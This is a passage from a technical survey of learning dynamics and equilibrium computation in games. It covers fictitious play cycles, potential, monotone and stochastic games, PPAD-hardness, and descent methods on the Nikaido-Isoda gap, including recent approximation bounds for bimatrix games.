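The formula for dV/dt explains why the players leave the equilibrium. Near the even mix, the correction term is approximately the total payoff at the pair (α, β) minus 2/3. At each of the six visited pairs, one player earns 1 and the other 0, so the term is about 1/3, which makes a small gap grow.

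This doesn't hurt the players, who together earn 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59. Both players' regret per round tends to zero, so the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

*Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (2009) studies a family of games that connects Shapley's game to the zero-sum case. The row player also earns c for being one ahead of the column player, and the column player loses c when their numbers match. Setting c = 0 gives Shapley's game. At c = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, subtracting 1 from the column player's payoffs and multiplying the result by c makes the game zero-sum. These changes leave best responses the same, so play converges. The weighted gap, which multiplies the column player's gain by c, then falls like e^(−t). *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) shows that the cycle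 still exists for c between 0 and 0.618.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, study such cycles using a graph whose nodes are the pure strategy profiles. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make the change without losing by it. They prove that if a cycle in this graph has no arrows leading out, the best response dynamics follow it from an open set of starting points. The graph depends only on how each player ranks the options, so changes in payoffs that keep the rankings also keep the cycle. Shapley's game has such a cycle when its payoffs have no ties. Jordan's 1993 game, with three players and two actions each, also has one.

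For cycles with outgoing arrows, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a polynomial-time test of stability. The answer is the same for the best response dynamics and for the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights.

### Potential games

In some general-sum games, one function P records every player's incentives. A game is a potential game if, for every player i, every profile z and every alternative w_i,

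u_i(w_i, z_-i) − u_i(z) = P(w_i, z_-i) − P(z).

Any game in which all players receive the same payoff is a potential game, with that payoff as P. The two friends choosing between cafés play such a game. The two firms that bring q_1 and q_2 units to a market also play a potential game, with P = 12(q_1 + q_2) − q_1² − q_1q_2 − q_2².

Suppose each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them. Let b_i be the best response towards which player i moves.

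1. P is linear in each player's mixed strategy, so player i's movement towards b_i changes P at the rate P(b_i, z_-i) − P(z).
2. By the definition of a potential, this rate is u_i(b_i, z_-i) − u_i(z), which is the gain g_i(z).
3. Adding the players' contributions gives dP/dt = V.

The potential therefore rises at exactly the rate V. It cannot rise by more than Δ, the difference between its largest and smallest values, so

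∫ V dt ≤ Δ

over any stretch of time. It follows that the smallest gap up to time T is at most Δ/T. The gap also tends to zero, because it changes at a bounded speed and could not keep returning to a positive level without making the integral infinite. For concave payoffs, as in the game with two firms, the tangent inequality gives dP/dt ≥ V, and the same conclusions hold.

In a potential game the gap need not fall steadily. Suppose both friends choose the better café with probability p. The gap is then 2(3p − 1)(1 − p). If they start at p = 0.4, both move towards p = 1, and the gap rises from 0.24 to 0.67 before it falls to zero. Their common payoff rises from 0.68 to 2, and this increase of 1.32 equals the integral of the gap over time. If they start at p = 0.34, close to the mixed equilibrium at 1/3, the gap is only 0.026 at first but later reaches the same peak, so a small gap does not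 mean that the players will stay where they are.

A similar bound holds if the change in P differs from each player's true gain by at most δ. In that case, dP/dt ≥ V − nδ, and the average gap up to time T is at most Δ/T + nδ.

### Potential games played in rounds

Continuous-time fictitious play follows the same path in logarithmic time, so its guarantee is much weaker. After a history of length s, the smallest gap so far is at most Δ/ln s. Discrete-time fictitious play also converges in potential games, but it can be extremely slow. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, credit this convergence result to Monderer and Shapley.

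Two players each choose a number from 1 to 5 and receive the same payoff as each other. They get 1 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 2), 3 at (2, 2), 4 at (2, 3), and so on up to 9 at (5, 5). All other pairs pay 0. The only equilibrium is (5, 5). Starting from (1, 1), fictitious play moves through the pairs with positive payoffs one at a time, in order of increasing payoff. Let r_k be the number of rounds it spends at the pair that pays k.

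The player who moves next compares the current number with the next one up. The next number earns one point more per round against what the opponent is doing now. But it would have earned nothing against the number that the opponent used in the previous two runs, where the current number earned k − 1 per round. The player therefore moves only when

r_k > (k − 1)(r_{k−1} + r_{k−2}).

If players keep their current choice when two numbers are tied, the runs last 1, 2, 7, 28, 141, 846, 5,923 and 47,384 rounds, and both players first choose 5 in round 54,333. With ten numbers instead of five, this takes about 8 · 10¹⁵ rounds. The gap becomes moderately small much sooner. Just before the players reach (5, 5), the gap of their averages is 0.27, in a game with payoffs up to 9.

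Simultaneous moves can also keep the friends from ever meeting. If the two cafés are equally good and the friends start at different ones, each may keep switching to where the other has just been. The averages of their choices approach an even mix, which is an equilibrium, although they never meet. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) shows that in some coordination games even the averages fail to converge. In those games, players whose rules gradually forget the past and include small random perturbations eventually coordinate with probability one.

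Methods that take small steps avoid the long runs. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that mirror descent, which includes projected gradient steps, reaches an ε-equilibrium of a potential game within O(1/ε²) steps. Each step raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of the squared movement, so the total squared movement is bounded and the earlier argument from small movements applies. The players may use different versions of the method.

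### Monotone games

A game is monotone if (F(z) − F(z')) · (z − z') ≤ 0 for all profiles z and z', where F lists the players' gradients. For a two-player matrix game, the left side is (x − x')ᵀS(y − y'), which has the same form as the correction term in dV/dt. Swapping x and x' reverses the sign of this expression, so the game is monotone only if the expression is always zero. The correction term then always vanishes, as it does in zero-sum games.

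The condition covers more games when payoffs are curved or there are more players. For the two firms, if the quantities in two profiles differ by a and b, the left side is −(a² + b² + (a + b)²), so their game is monotone. Zero-sum polymatrix games are also monotone.

The literature on monotone games uses two gaps. In *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, Cai and Zheng (2023) call V the total gap. They use "gap function" for the gap from variational inequalities, which is the earlier gradient bound W(z) = max over w of F(z) · (w − z). For concave payoffs, V ≤ W. The two are equal in matrix games, where payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy.

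A bound on W is stronger in general. Suppose the gradient of each payoff is β-Lipschitz in the player's own strategy, and let D be the diameter of the strategy set. If all players consider moving a fraction s of the way towards the profile that achieves W, their separate gains add up to at least sW − s²βD²/2. Choosing s = W/(βD²), if this is at most 1, gives

V ≥ W²/(2βD²).

So a rate of 1/T for W gives 1/T for V, but a rate of 1/T for V guarantees only 1/√T for W. Three results for the last iterate use different measures:

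| Result | Method | Rate | Measure | Strategy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues | Optimistic gradient | 1/√T | V, over a bounded set of deviations | Unbounded |
| Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng | Extragradient, optimistic gradient | 1/√T | W | Any closed convex set |
| Cai and Zheng | Accelerated optimistic gradient | 1/T | W | Closed, bounded, convex |

Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) proved the first result in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*. They show that some iterate has a gradient of order 1/√T, and that after that iterate the gradient can grow by at most a constant factor. Their proof also assumes that the derivative of F is Lipschitz.

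Regret also matters to players who don't know whether their opponents use the same method. Golowich and colleagues note that extragradient can have regret proportional to T if its trial steps count as rounds. Optimistic gradient avoids this because it uses only gradients at strategies the players actually played. Cai and Zheng combine optimistic gradient with the pull towards the starting point that accelerated methods use. If all players use the combined method in a monotone game, W falls like 1/T. With smaller steps, a player also has regret of order √T against arbitrary opponents. A version that adapts its step size to the observed gradients achieves both guarantees.

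The 1/T rate also bounds each player's dynamic regret, which is the sum over rounds of the gain g_i the player could have made by switching to a best response in that round. Since g_i ≤ V, a gap of order 1/t in round t gives a dynamic regret of order at most ln T. With a gap of order 1/√t, the bound would be of order √T.

### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A stationary strategy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state. Each player's total payoff is the expected sum of their payoffs in each round, where a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ < 1.

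The gap is defined the same way in stochastic games. If a player's opponents use stationary strategies, the player faces an ordinary single-player decision problem. Such a problem always has an optimal stationary strategy, so it is enough to consider stationary deviations. But a player's payoff need not be concave in their own strategy, so V ≤ W can fail.

Suppose a single player must go right in two rooms in a row to earn 1, and a wrong turn ends the game. Ignoring discounting, a player who goes right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ earns p₁p₂. At p₁ = p₂ = 0 the gradient is zero, although the player could gain 1. Now suppose the game starts in the second room with probability 0.1. The payoff becomes p₂(0.9p₁ + 0.1), and at the same point W = 0.1 while V = 1.

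A weaker inequality still holds, which is another form of gradient domination. Let a(s) be the most that player i could gain in state s by changing one action and then returning to the current strategy. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s under the current strategies, and let d'(s) be the same number after player i switches to a best response.

1. To first order, the most that player i can gain is the sum of d(s) · a(s) over all states.
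2. The true gain from the best response is at most the sum of d'(s) · a(s).
3. If d'(s) ≤ C · d(s) for every state, the true gain is at most C times the first-order gain.

Adding up the players gives

V ≤ C · W ≤ C · D · r,

where r is the residual. In the example the player visits the second room with probability 0.1 now and would visit it for certain after switching, so C = 10, and the bound is exact. If every state has a starting probability of at least m, then C ≤ 1/((1 − γ)m). For γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01 this is 10,000, so the residual must be tiny before it guarantees a small gap.

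If every state has a positive starting probability, gradient domination implies that a profile with zero residual is an equilibrium, but not that gradient steps reach such a profile. Gradient steps do reach one in Markov potential games, where the whole stochastic game has a potential, because each small enough step raises the potential. But a stochastic game with a single state is an ordinary repeated game, so the cycles described in earlier sections can occur in stochastic games too.

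### Linear payoffs from occupancy measures

In some stochastic games, a change of variables makes the payoffs linear. In the example with two rooms, the player can choose how often each combination of room and action occurs instead of the probabilities p₁ and p₂. The payoff is then the frequency of going right in the second room. The allowed frequencies form a polytope, because the visits to the second room must equal the arrivals from the first room plus the starts there.

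Etesami applied this idea in 2022 to games in which each player controls a separate state that the others cannot affect. For example, the players may be households with solar panels and batteries, where each household's state is its stored energy and the price of extra energy depends on everyone's demand. A player's occupancy measure is how often, in the long run, the player is in each state and takes each action there. Each payoff is linear in each player's occupancy measure separately, just as payoffs in an ordinary matrix game are linear in each player's mixed strategy. If the others could affect a player's state, the set of occupancy measures available to that player would depend on their strategies.

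Qin and Etesami (2023), in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies*, extend the method to players who don't know how their own state evolves and see only their own states, actions and payoffs. Each player estimates the transition probabilities and updates the occupancy measure by mirror descent. After a number of episodes of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, the following quantity is at most ε with high probability:

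max over w of the average over episodes k of Ψ(z_k, w).

Qin and Etesami call this the averaged Nikaido-Isoda gap. The maximum is outside the average, so each player is compared with one fixed deviation for all episodes. The averaged gap equals the sum of the players' average regrets, and it can be small even when the gap is large in every episode. In Shapley's game it tends to zero under fictitious play, although the gap of the strategies played is 1 in every round and the gap of their averages stays above 0.27. A small averaged gap therefore guarantees an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but not an approximate Nash equilibrium. To prove convergence to an ε-equilibrium, Qin and Etesami assume a unique equilibrium q* with F(q) · (q* − q) > 0 at every other profile q. They give no rate.

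### Best responses in zero-sum stochastic games

Two-player zero-sum stochastic games allow a stronger result. Leslie and others extended the best response dynamics to them in 2020, using an estimate v(s) of the value of each state. In state s, the players face an auxiliary matrix game whose entries are the immediate payoff plus γ times the expected estimate for the next state. The proof combines a fast process with a slow one:

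1. While the estimates hardly change, each auxiliary game is a fixed zero-sum matrix game. Its duality gap falls like e^(−t), and its payoff approaches its value.
2. Each estimate v(s) moves slowly towards the payoff of its auxiliary game, so in effect it moves towards that game's value.
3. Take any two sets of estimates and replace each estimate by the value of its auxiliary game. The largest difference between the two sets is then at most γ times what it was, as Shapley proved in 1953. The estimates therefore converge to the true values.

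Once the estimates are correct, if the gap in every auxiliary game is at most ε, then the gap in the whole stochastic game is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

This proof assumes that the players share one set of estimates. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, each player keeps a separate set, so the auxiliary payoff matrices Q¹ and Q² need not add up to zero. Let L be the sum of the two best-response payoffs. Then

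dL/dt = −L + αᵀ(Q¹ + Q²)β,

and the last term may be positive. Let m be the largest absolute entry of Q¹ + Q², and choose λ slightly above 1 with γλ < 1. Whenever L is above λm, it falls, because the last term is at most m. So max(L − λm, 0) is a Lyapunov function. After the fast process settles, the players' estimates for a state add up to at most λm in absolute value. The immediate payoffs cancel in the slow update, which therefore moves the entries of Q¹ + Q² towards numbers no larger than γλm. Since γλ < 1, m tends to zero, and the auxiliary games become zero-sum in the limit.

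If the immediate payoffs add up to as much as d instead of 0, the errors in the estimates are eventually at most d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²), which is about 211d for γ = 0.9. Baudin and Laraki prove convergence without requiring the estimates to change more slowly than the strategies, and they also cover stochastic games in which all players have the same payoffs. None of these proofs gives a convergence rate.

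### Uncoupled dynamics

In most of these dynamics, players use only their own payoffs and the strategies they observe. Hart and Mas-Colell call such dynamics uncoupled, and they proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A version of Jordan's game illustrates the main idea. Three players choose heads with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three probabilities are 1/2. Assuming that a smooth uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in this game and in all games close to it leads to a contradiction.

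1. Take a profile near the equilibrium with x₂ = 1/2, so that player 1 is indifferent. By changing the payoffs of players 2 and 3 slightly, we can make them indifferent as well, and the profile becomes the only equilibrium of the new game.
2. The dynamic must rest at that equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games and the rule is uncoupled, so player 1 does not move at this profile in the original game either.
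3. Near the equilibrium, player 1's velocity is therefore approximately a(x₂ − 1/2) for some number a. In the same way, player 2's is b(x₃ − 1/2) and player 3's is c(x₁ − 1/2).
4. Small deviations grow or shrink like e^(κt), where κ³ = abc. Unless abc = 0, at least one of the three cube roots has a positive real part, so the players move away from the equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not address the degenerate case. It covers deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies and the player's own payoffs, so it does not rule out random search. It also implies that no such rule can steadily lower the gap to zero in every game. A player can calculate their own gain, but not how changing strategy would affect other players' gains.

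### PPAD-hardness

Even if the players tell each other all their payoffs, finding a profile with a small gap may take too long. PPAD is a class of problems that can be stated as finding the end of a path in a huge graph. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes a node's neighbours. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps.

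Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to two-player games with n strategies per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 1/n. A profile with gap V ≤ ε is an ε-equilibrium, so finding a profile with V ≤ 1/n in these games is also PPAD-hard. Therefore, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no dynamic with steps computable in polynomial time brings the gap below 1/n within polynomially many rounds in every two-player game.

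Qin and Etesami use a weaker measure because their class contains every finite game when each player has only one state, so a polynomial bound on V itself would give a polynomial-time solution to a PPAD-hard problem. Anagnostides and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for no-regret algorithms. If all players use them and their strategies converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium, so the strategies cannot converge quickly in every game.

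The hardness result applies to gaps that shrink as the game grows. In two-player games, descent on the players' regret reaches a fixed, moderate gap in polynomial time.

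## Algorithms that minimise the gap directly

The previous sections used the gap V only to measure the progress of learning dynamics. Because V is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, an algorithm can also search for an equilibrium by choosing steps that reduce V. Choosing these steps requires knowing every player's payoffs, so this is a method for computing equilibria rather than a way for separate players to learn.

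One obstacle is that V usually has kinks. In the game U(x, y) = xy, the gap is |x| + |y|, which has no gradient on the axes. Elsewhere the gradient has length √2 however close the equilibrium is, so gradient steps don't get shorter unless the step size is reduced.

The other obstacle is that V can have stationary points, where no small change lowers it, that are not equilibria. Suppose two players choose any real numbers x and y, with payoffs

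u_1 = −(x − f(y))²/2, u_2 = −(y − f(x))²/2, where f(t) = 4t − t³ − 3.

Each player wants to hit a target set by the other's number, and there is an equilibrium near x = y = −2.10. At (1, 1) both targets are 0, so each player could gain 1/2 by deviating, and V = 1. If player 1 lowers their number slightly, player 2's target falls at the same rate, so player 1's gain from deviating shrinks while player 2's grows. V has a local minimum at (1, 1), and descent on V from nearby points ends there instead of at the equilibrium.

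### Smoothing the gap

The usual way to remove the kinks is to penalise deviations for their length. For α > 0, the regularised gap is

V_α(z) = max over w of [Ψ(z, w) − (α/2)‖z − w‖²].

Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006), in *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions*, credit the idea to Fukushima's work on variational inequalities and Gürkan and Pang's work on games. They assume each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, which makes the expression in brackets strongly concave in w. If two different deviations w and w' both achieved the maximum, their midpoint would do better by at least (α/8)‖w − w'‖², so the maximiser w_α(z) is unique.

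Because the maximiser is unique, V_α has a gradient if the payoffs do. Danskin's theorem, a version of the envelope theorem used earlier, says that one can find it by holding w fixed at w_α(z) and differentiating the bracket in z. For U(x, y) = xy the bracket is

w₁y − xw₂ − (α/2)[(w₁ − x)² + (w₂ − y)²].

Near the equilibrium, the maximiser is w₁ = x + y/α and w₂ = y − x/α. Differentiating with w fixed gives −w₂ + α(w₁ − x) = x/α in x and y/α in y, so V_α = (x² + y²)/(2α). Its graph there is a round bowl, while the graph of the gap is the tip of an upside-down pyramid. At (0.1, 0.1) the gap is 0.2, while V_α is 0.01 for α = 1 and about 0.10 for α = 0.1.

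The regularised gap is never negative, since w = z is allowed, and it is zero at every equilibrium because V_α ≤ V. Conversely, let all players consider moving only a fraction s of the way to their best responses, as in the earlier comparison of V and W. The total gain is at least sV(z), and the penalty is at most s²αD²/2. Choosing the best s gives

V(z) ≤ max(2V_α(z), D√(2αV_α(z))).

Because of the square root, a program that stops when V_α is small needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks V.

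Without concavity, V_α can be zero far from equilibrium. In an example from *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games*, two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and receive payoffs x²y and −xy². At (0, 1) the first player could gain 1 by moving to x = 1. But with α = 2 the penalty for moving to x equals the gain, x², so V_α = 0.

### When stationary points are equilibria

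Smoothing does nothing about the second obstacle. Von Heusinger and Kanzow therefore look for a condition under which the direction d = w_α(z) − z always leads downhill. Differentiating V_α along d gives at most

the sum over players of [∇u_i(w_i, z_-i) − ∇u_i(z)] · d,

where ∇u_i is the gradient in all players' strategies and w = w_α(z). If this sum is negative whenever w_α(z) ≠ z, a stationary point must satisfy w_α(z) = z, which makes it an equilibrium. With quadratic payoffs the sum equals (F(w) − F(z)) · (w − z), so the condition is a strict form of monotonicity. In the example with moving targets, the payoffs are already strongly concave and need no smoothing. At (1, 1) the best responses are (0, 0), and the sum is 0.

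The condition does not make V_α convex. *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008) gives an example in which two players choose numbers x and y, each at least 1, and receive −x²/2 − 3xy/4 and −y²/2 − 3xy/4. Near the equilibrium (1, 1), the regularised gap curves downwards when one number rises and the other falls, for every α. The condition still holds everywhere, so descent cannot get stuck.

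Nor is the condition necessary. For U(x, y) = xy the sum is always 0, yet V_α is a convex bowl near the equilibrium.

### Removing the constraints

Minimising V_α still requires keeping z inside the strategy set, because outside it w = z is not allowed and V_α can be negative. For example, if a single player maximises x on [0, 1], then V_α is 0 at the solution x = 1 but −1 − α/2 at x = 2, so an unconstrained descent method would move past the solution.

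Subtracting a second regularised gap with a larger parameter β fixes this, provided that the payoffs are defined outside the strategy set. Von Heusinger and Kanzow show that for every vector z

((β − α)/2)‖z − w_β(z)‖² ≤ V_α(z) − V_β(z) ≤ ((β − α)/2)‖z − w_α(z)‖².

The lower bound holds because w_β(z) is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines V_α, where its penalty is smaller by (β − α)/2 times its squared distance from z. The upper bound follows in the same way, with w_α(z) as a candidate in the maximum that defines V_β. The difference V_α − V_β is therefore never negative, and it is zero only where w_β(z) = z, at an equilibrium. In the one-player example, it equals (β − α)/2 at x = 2.

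With shared constraints, the same construction works and finds the variational equilibria if deviations range over the fixed joint set. If each player's allowed deviations depend on the other players' choices, even the regularised gap can be nondifferentiable at some points.

Von Heusinger and Kanzow minimised the difference by gradient steps, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.05. This took 3 steps on a game between two firms, compared with 26 for the relaxation algorithm described next. It took 18 steps compared with 34 on a model of three polluters along a river, and 13 compared with 40 on an electricity market. Each gradient step solves two maximisation problems instead of one, so the gradient method solved fewer in total on the first and third games and about the same number on the river game. The two methods used different stopping rules, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

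### The relaxation algorithm

Let Z(z) be the profile that maximises Ψ(z, w) over w, so that each player's strategy in Z(z) is a best response to z. The relaxation algorithm, which Uryasev and Rubinstein introduced in 1994, repeats the step

z_{s+1} = (1 − a_s)z_s + a_s Z(z_s), with 0 < a_s ≤ 1.

With a_s = 1/(s + 1), this is fictitious play. In the earlier two-firm market, the best responses are 6 − q_2/2 and 6 − q_1/2, and the equilibrium is (4, 4). We start at (2, 0), where V = 41, and use a_s = 1/2.

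1. The best responses are (6, 5). The average of (2, 0) and (6, 5) is (4, 2.5), where V = 2.81.
2. The best responses are now (4.75, 4). The average is (4.375, 3.25), where V = 0.32.

Each step divides the error in the firms' total quantity by 4 and multiplies the error in the difference between their quantities by 3/4.

Averaging matters more when there are more firms. If three firms bring nothing to this market, each firm's best response is 6 units. If all three bring 6, the best response is 0. With a_s = 1 they would jump between 0 and 6 forever, while a_s = 1/2 takes them to the equilibrium of 3 units each in one step.

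Berridge and Krawczyk state the convergence theorem. The algorithm converges to a unique equilibrium under these conditions:

- The strategy set is convex, closed and bounded.
- Z(z) is a single profile that varies continuously with z.
- Ψ is "weakly convex" in z and "weakly concave" in w, which every smooth function satisfies.
- The curvature of Ψ in z exceeds its curvature in w by a definite amount. For smooth payoffs it is enough that the matrix of second derivatives in z minus the matrix of second derivatives in w, both taken at w = z, is positive definite.
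- The steps a_s tend to zero, but their sum is infinite.

Writing out the second derivatives shows that the matrix in the fourth condition is −(J + Jᵀ), where J is the derivative of F, so the condition is again a strict form of monotonicity. For the two firms, the matrix has 4 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, so it is positive definite. For U(x, y) = xy, the matrix is zero.

Steps that shrink like 1/s give slow convergence in practice. Berridge and Krawczyk found that a constant step of 1/2 usually worked well, although the theorem doesn't cover it. *Relaxation algorithms to find Nash equilibria with economic applications* (Krawczyk and Uryasev, 2000) proves convergence for steps that minimise V at the next profile. Finding such a step takes a lot of computation, because every trial value of a_s requires new best responses.

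Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2008) replace Z(z) with w_α(z) and try step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on until V_α falls by a required amount. Under the descent condition above, every limit point of the resulting sequence is an equilibrium, even if the strategy set is unbounded. In the river game, V_α fell from 91 to below 10⁻¹² in eight full steps. In a model of ten users who share an internet link, full steps alternated between two profiles forever, while this line search chose 1/4 every time and finished in seven steps.

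### One gradient step instead of a best response

For payoffs that are not concave, even a single evaluation of V or V_α may be out of reach, since it requires each player's global maximum. Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, let each player take only one gradient step of size η:

G_η(z) = the sum over players of [u_i(z_i + η∇_i u_i(z), z_-i) − u_i(z)].

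They assume that the strategy sets are unbounded and that the payoffs' gradients are L-Lipschitz. If η ≤ 1/L, then

(η/2)‖F(z)‖² ≤ G_η(z) ≤ (3η/2)‖F(z)‖².

G_η is therefore zero exactly where each player's gradient with respect to their own strategy is zero. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, these points are the equilibria. For U(x, y) = xy on the whole plane, G_η = η(x² + y²), so gradient descent on G_η moves straight towards (0, 0), while V is infinite everywhere except (0, 0).

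If the payoffs are not concave, a zero of G_η may be a bad outcome for a player. For U(x, y) = (x − y)² on the plane, G_η = 8η(x − y)², which is zero whenever x = y. At these points the maximising player gets the lowest possible payoff, and the game has no equilibrium. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that G_η is convex for all quadratic payoffs, concave or not, which makes its zeros easy to find even when they are not equilibria.

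Descent on G_η can also stop before reaching zero. In the game with moving targets, G_η = (2η − η²)V, so G_η has the same local minimum as V at (1, 1). The general theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient of G_η is zero. Convergence to a zero of G_η at a geometric rate also requires ‖∇G_η‖² to be at least a fixed multiple of G_η. This condition holds for quadratic payoffs if G_η reaches zero anywhere. Computing ∇G_η requires second derivatives of the payoffs, which Raghunathan and colleagues approximate by the difference between two gradients.

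### Steepest descent in zero-sum matrix games

In a zero-sum matrix game V is convex, so it has no false minima, and only the kinks remain. Fasoulakis and colleagues leave them in place and compute the direction in which V falls fastest. Suppose the players at z = (x, y) move a small fraction ε of the way towards (x', y'). Only rows that are best responses to y and columns that are best responses to x matter at first, so V changes at the rate

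max over best rows i of (Ry')_i − min over best columns j of (Rᵀx')_j − V(z).

If (x', y') is an equilibrium, the first term is at most the value of the game and the second is at least the value, so the rate is at most −V(z). The best direction reduces V at least as fast, and finding it doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. It solves a linear program that has constraints only for the best rows and columns and splits into one program for x' and one for y'.

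Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock, where the gap is 2. Paper is the only best response, so the program's solution is for both to move towards scissors, which beats paper. The gap along this line is smallest a third of the way, at (2/3, 0, 1/3), where it is 2/3 and rock and paper are both best responses. The program now has to account for both, and its solution is (0, 2/3, 1/3). Moving halfway to that point brings both players to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the exact equilibrium.

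In larger games a row that is slightly worse than the best may overtake it after a tiny step. The program therefore also includes all rows and columns within ρ of the best. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε = ρ/2, no excluded row or column can become a best response during the step. Then

V(new profile) ≤ (1 − ε)V(z) + ε · [max over included rows of (Ry')_i − min over included columns of (Rᵀx')_j].

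The linear program minimises the bracket, and an equilibrium would make the bracket at most 0, so each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, the gap falls to a hundredth of its initial value within 90 steps, whatever the payoff matrix. This rate has none of the game-dependent constants that slow the gradient methods. However, each step requires solving a linear program, and at ρ = 1 that program is the whole game, so one step solves it.

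In the experiments, the program included each player's 100 best responses instead of using a fixed ρ. Fasoulakis and colleagues stopped at a gap of 0.01 and compared their method's running time with that of optimistic gradient. Their method was slower in small games but became faster at about 18,000 strategies per player for uniformly random payoffs and about 5,000 for Gaussian payoffs. For payoff matrices of rank 10, it was faster above 1,000 strategies. Solving the full linear program took far longer than either method.

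The target gap of 0.01 is easy to reach in such games. One of the two starting points plays every strategy with equal probability, which already gives a gap of about 0.017 with 18,000 strategies and uniformly random payoffs. Starting from pure strategies is a harder test, and the new method had a clearer advantage there. It sometimes got stuck when the target was much more accurate.

### Approximate equilibria of bimatrix games

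In a bimatrix game, where the two players have unrelated payoff matrices, the gap is no longer convex, and because the problem is PPAD-hard, a fast method for reaching very small gaps is unlikely to exist. Researchers have therefore looked for the smallest ε that an algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε bounds each player's gain from deviating, so the gap, which is the sum of the two gains, can be as large as 2ε.

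Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou need only three strategies to construct a pair from which neither player can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. They start with any row strategy x, let y be a best response to x, and let x' be a best response to y. The row player mixes x and x' equally, and the column player uses y. The row player's gain from deviating is half of what it would be when playing x alone, so it is at most 1/2. The column player can gain nothing against x and at most 1 against x', so its gain against the equal mixture is also at most 1/2.

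Tsaknakis and Spirakis improved the guarantee to 0.3393 by descent. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. Minimise the larger of the two gains. At each profile, first make the gains equal without raising the larger one, then solve a linear program for the direction of steepest descent. Stop when no direction helps by more than a small tolerance.
2. The result may be far from equilibrium. The last linear program also supplies, through its dual solution, a mix of near-best responses for each player. Combine these with the stationary profile to build a better one.

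Each guarantee has an extra error δ, which can be made arbitrarily small with more computation. The 0.3393 guarantee remained the best known for 15 years, until *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) improved it to 1/3. The new algorithm keeps the descent phase but considers more strategies in the second phase for the cases that had limited the older algorithm.

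Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to about 0.3095. A better analysis of the two earlier algorithms could not have achieved this, because each does no better than its guarantee on some games. OpenAI's Codex proposed the new algorithm, which adds further mixing steps after the descent phase, and developed the proof. The analysis describes each step by inequalities between a few payoffs and gains, as in the proof for 1/2, so finding the worst case becomes an optimisation problem whose size does not depend on the number of strategies.

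For symmetric games, where the players have the same options and swapping their roles changes nothing, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

These numbers cannot fall to zero unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong. Li and Li note that, for any fixed ε, an algorithm exists whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. They also cite Rubinstein's result that, if PPAD is as hard as assumed, no algorithm can be faster than this once ε is below some small constant. The limit lies somewhere between that constant and 0.3095, but nobody knows where.

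### Sampled payoffs and games with leaders

Marrinan and colleagues minimise the regularised gap when each payoff is an average over random events. The gradient of V_α depends on w_α(z), which they can only approximate from samples. Each outer step therefore estimates w_α(z) with an inner loop of sampled gradient steps, then uses the estimate to take one projected step on V_α. With a constant step size, reducing the expected residual of the minimisation problem to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² outer steps and 1/ε⁴ samples, so 10 times the accuracy requires 10,000 times as many samples. The method doesn't require the game to be monotone or to have a potential. It finds a stationary point of V_α, which is an equilibrium only under an additional condition like the one above.

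The regularised gap can also serve as a penalty in another game. In a multi-leader-follower game, several leaders, such as electricity producers who set prices, move first, and the followers then play a game among themselves. The usual methods replace the followers' game with its first-order conditions, and solving the resulting problem often requires second derivatives. *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* penalises the leaders according to the followers' regularised gap, which turns the two levels into a single game without using derivatives of the followers' payoffs.

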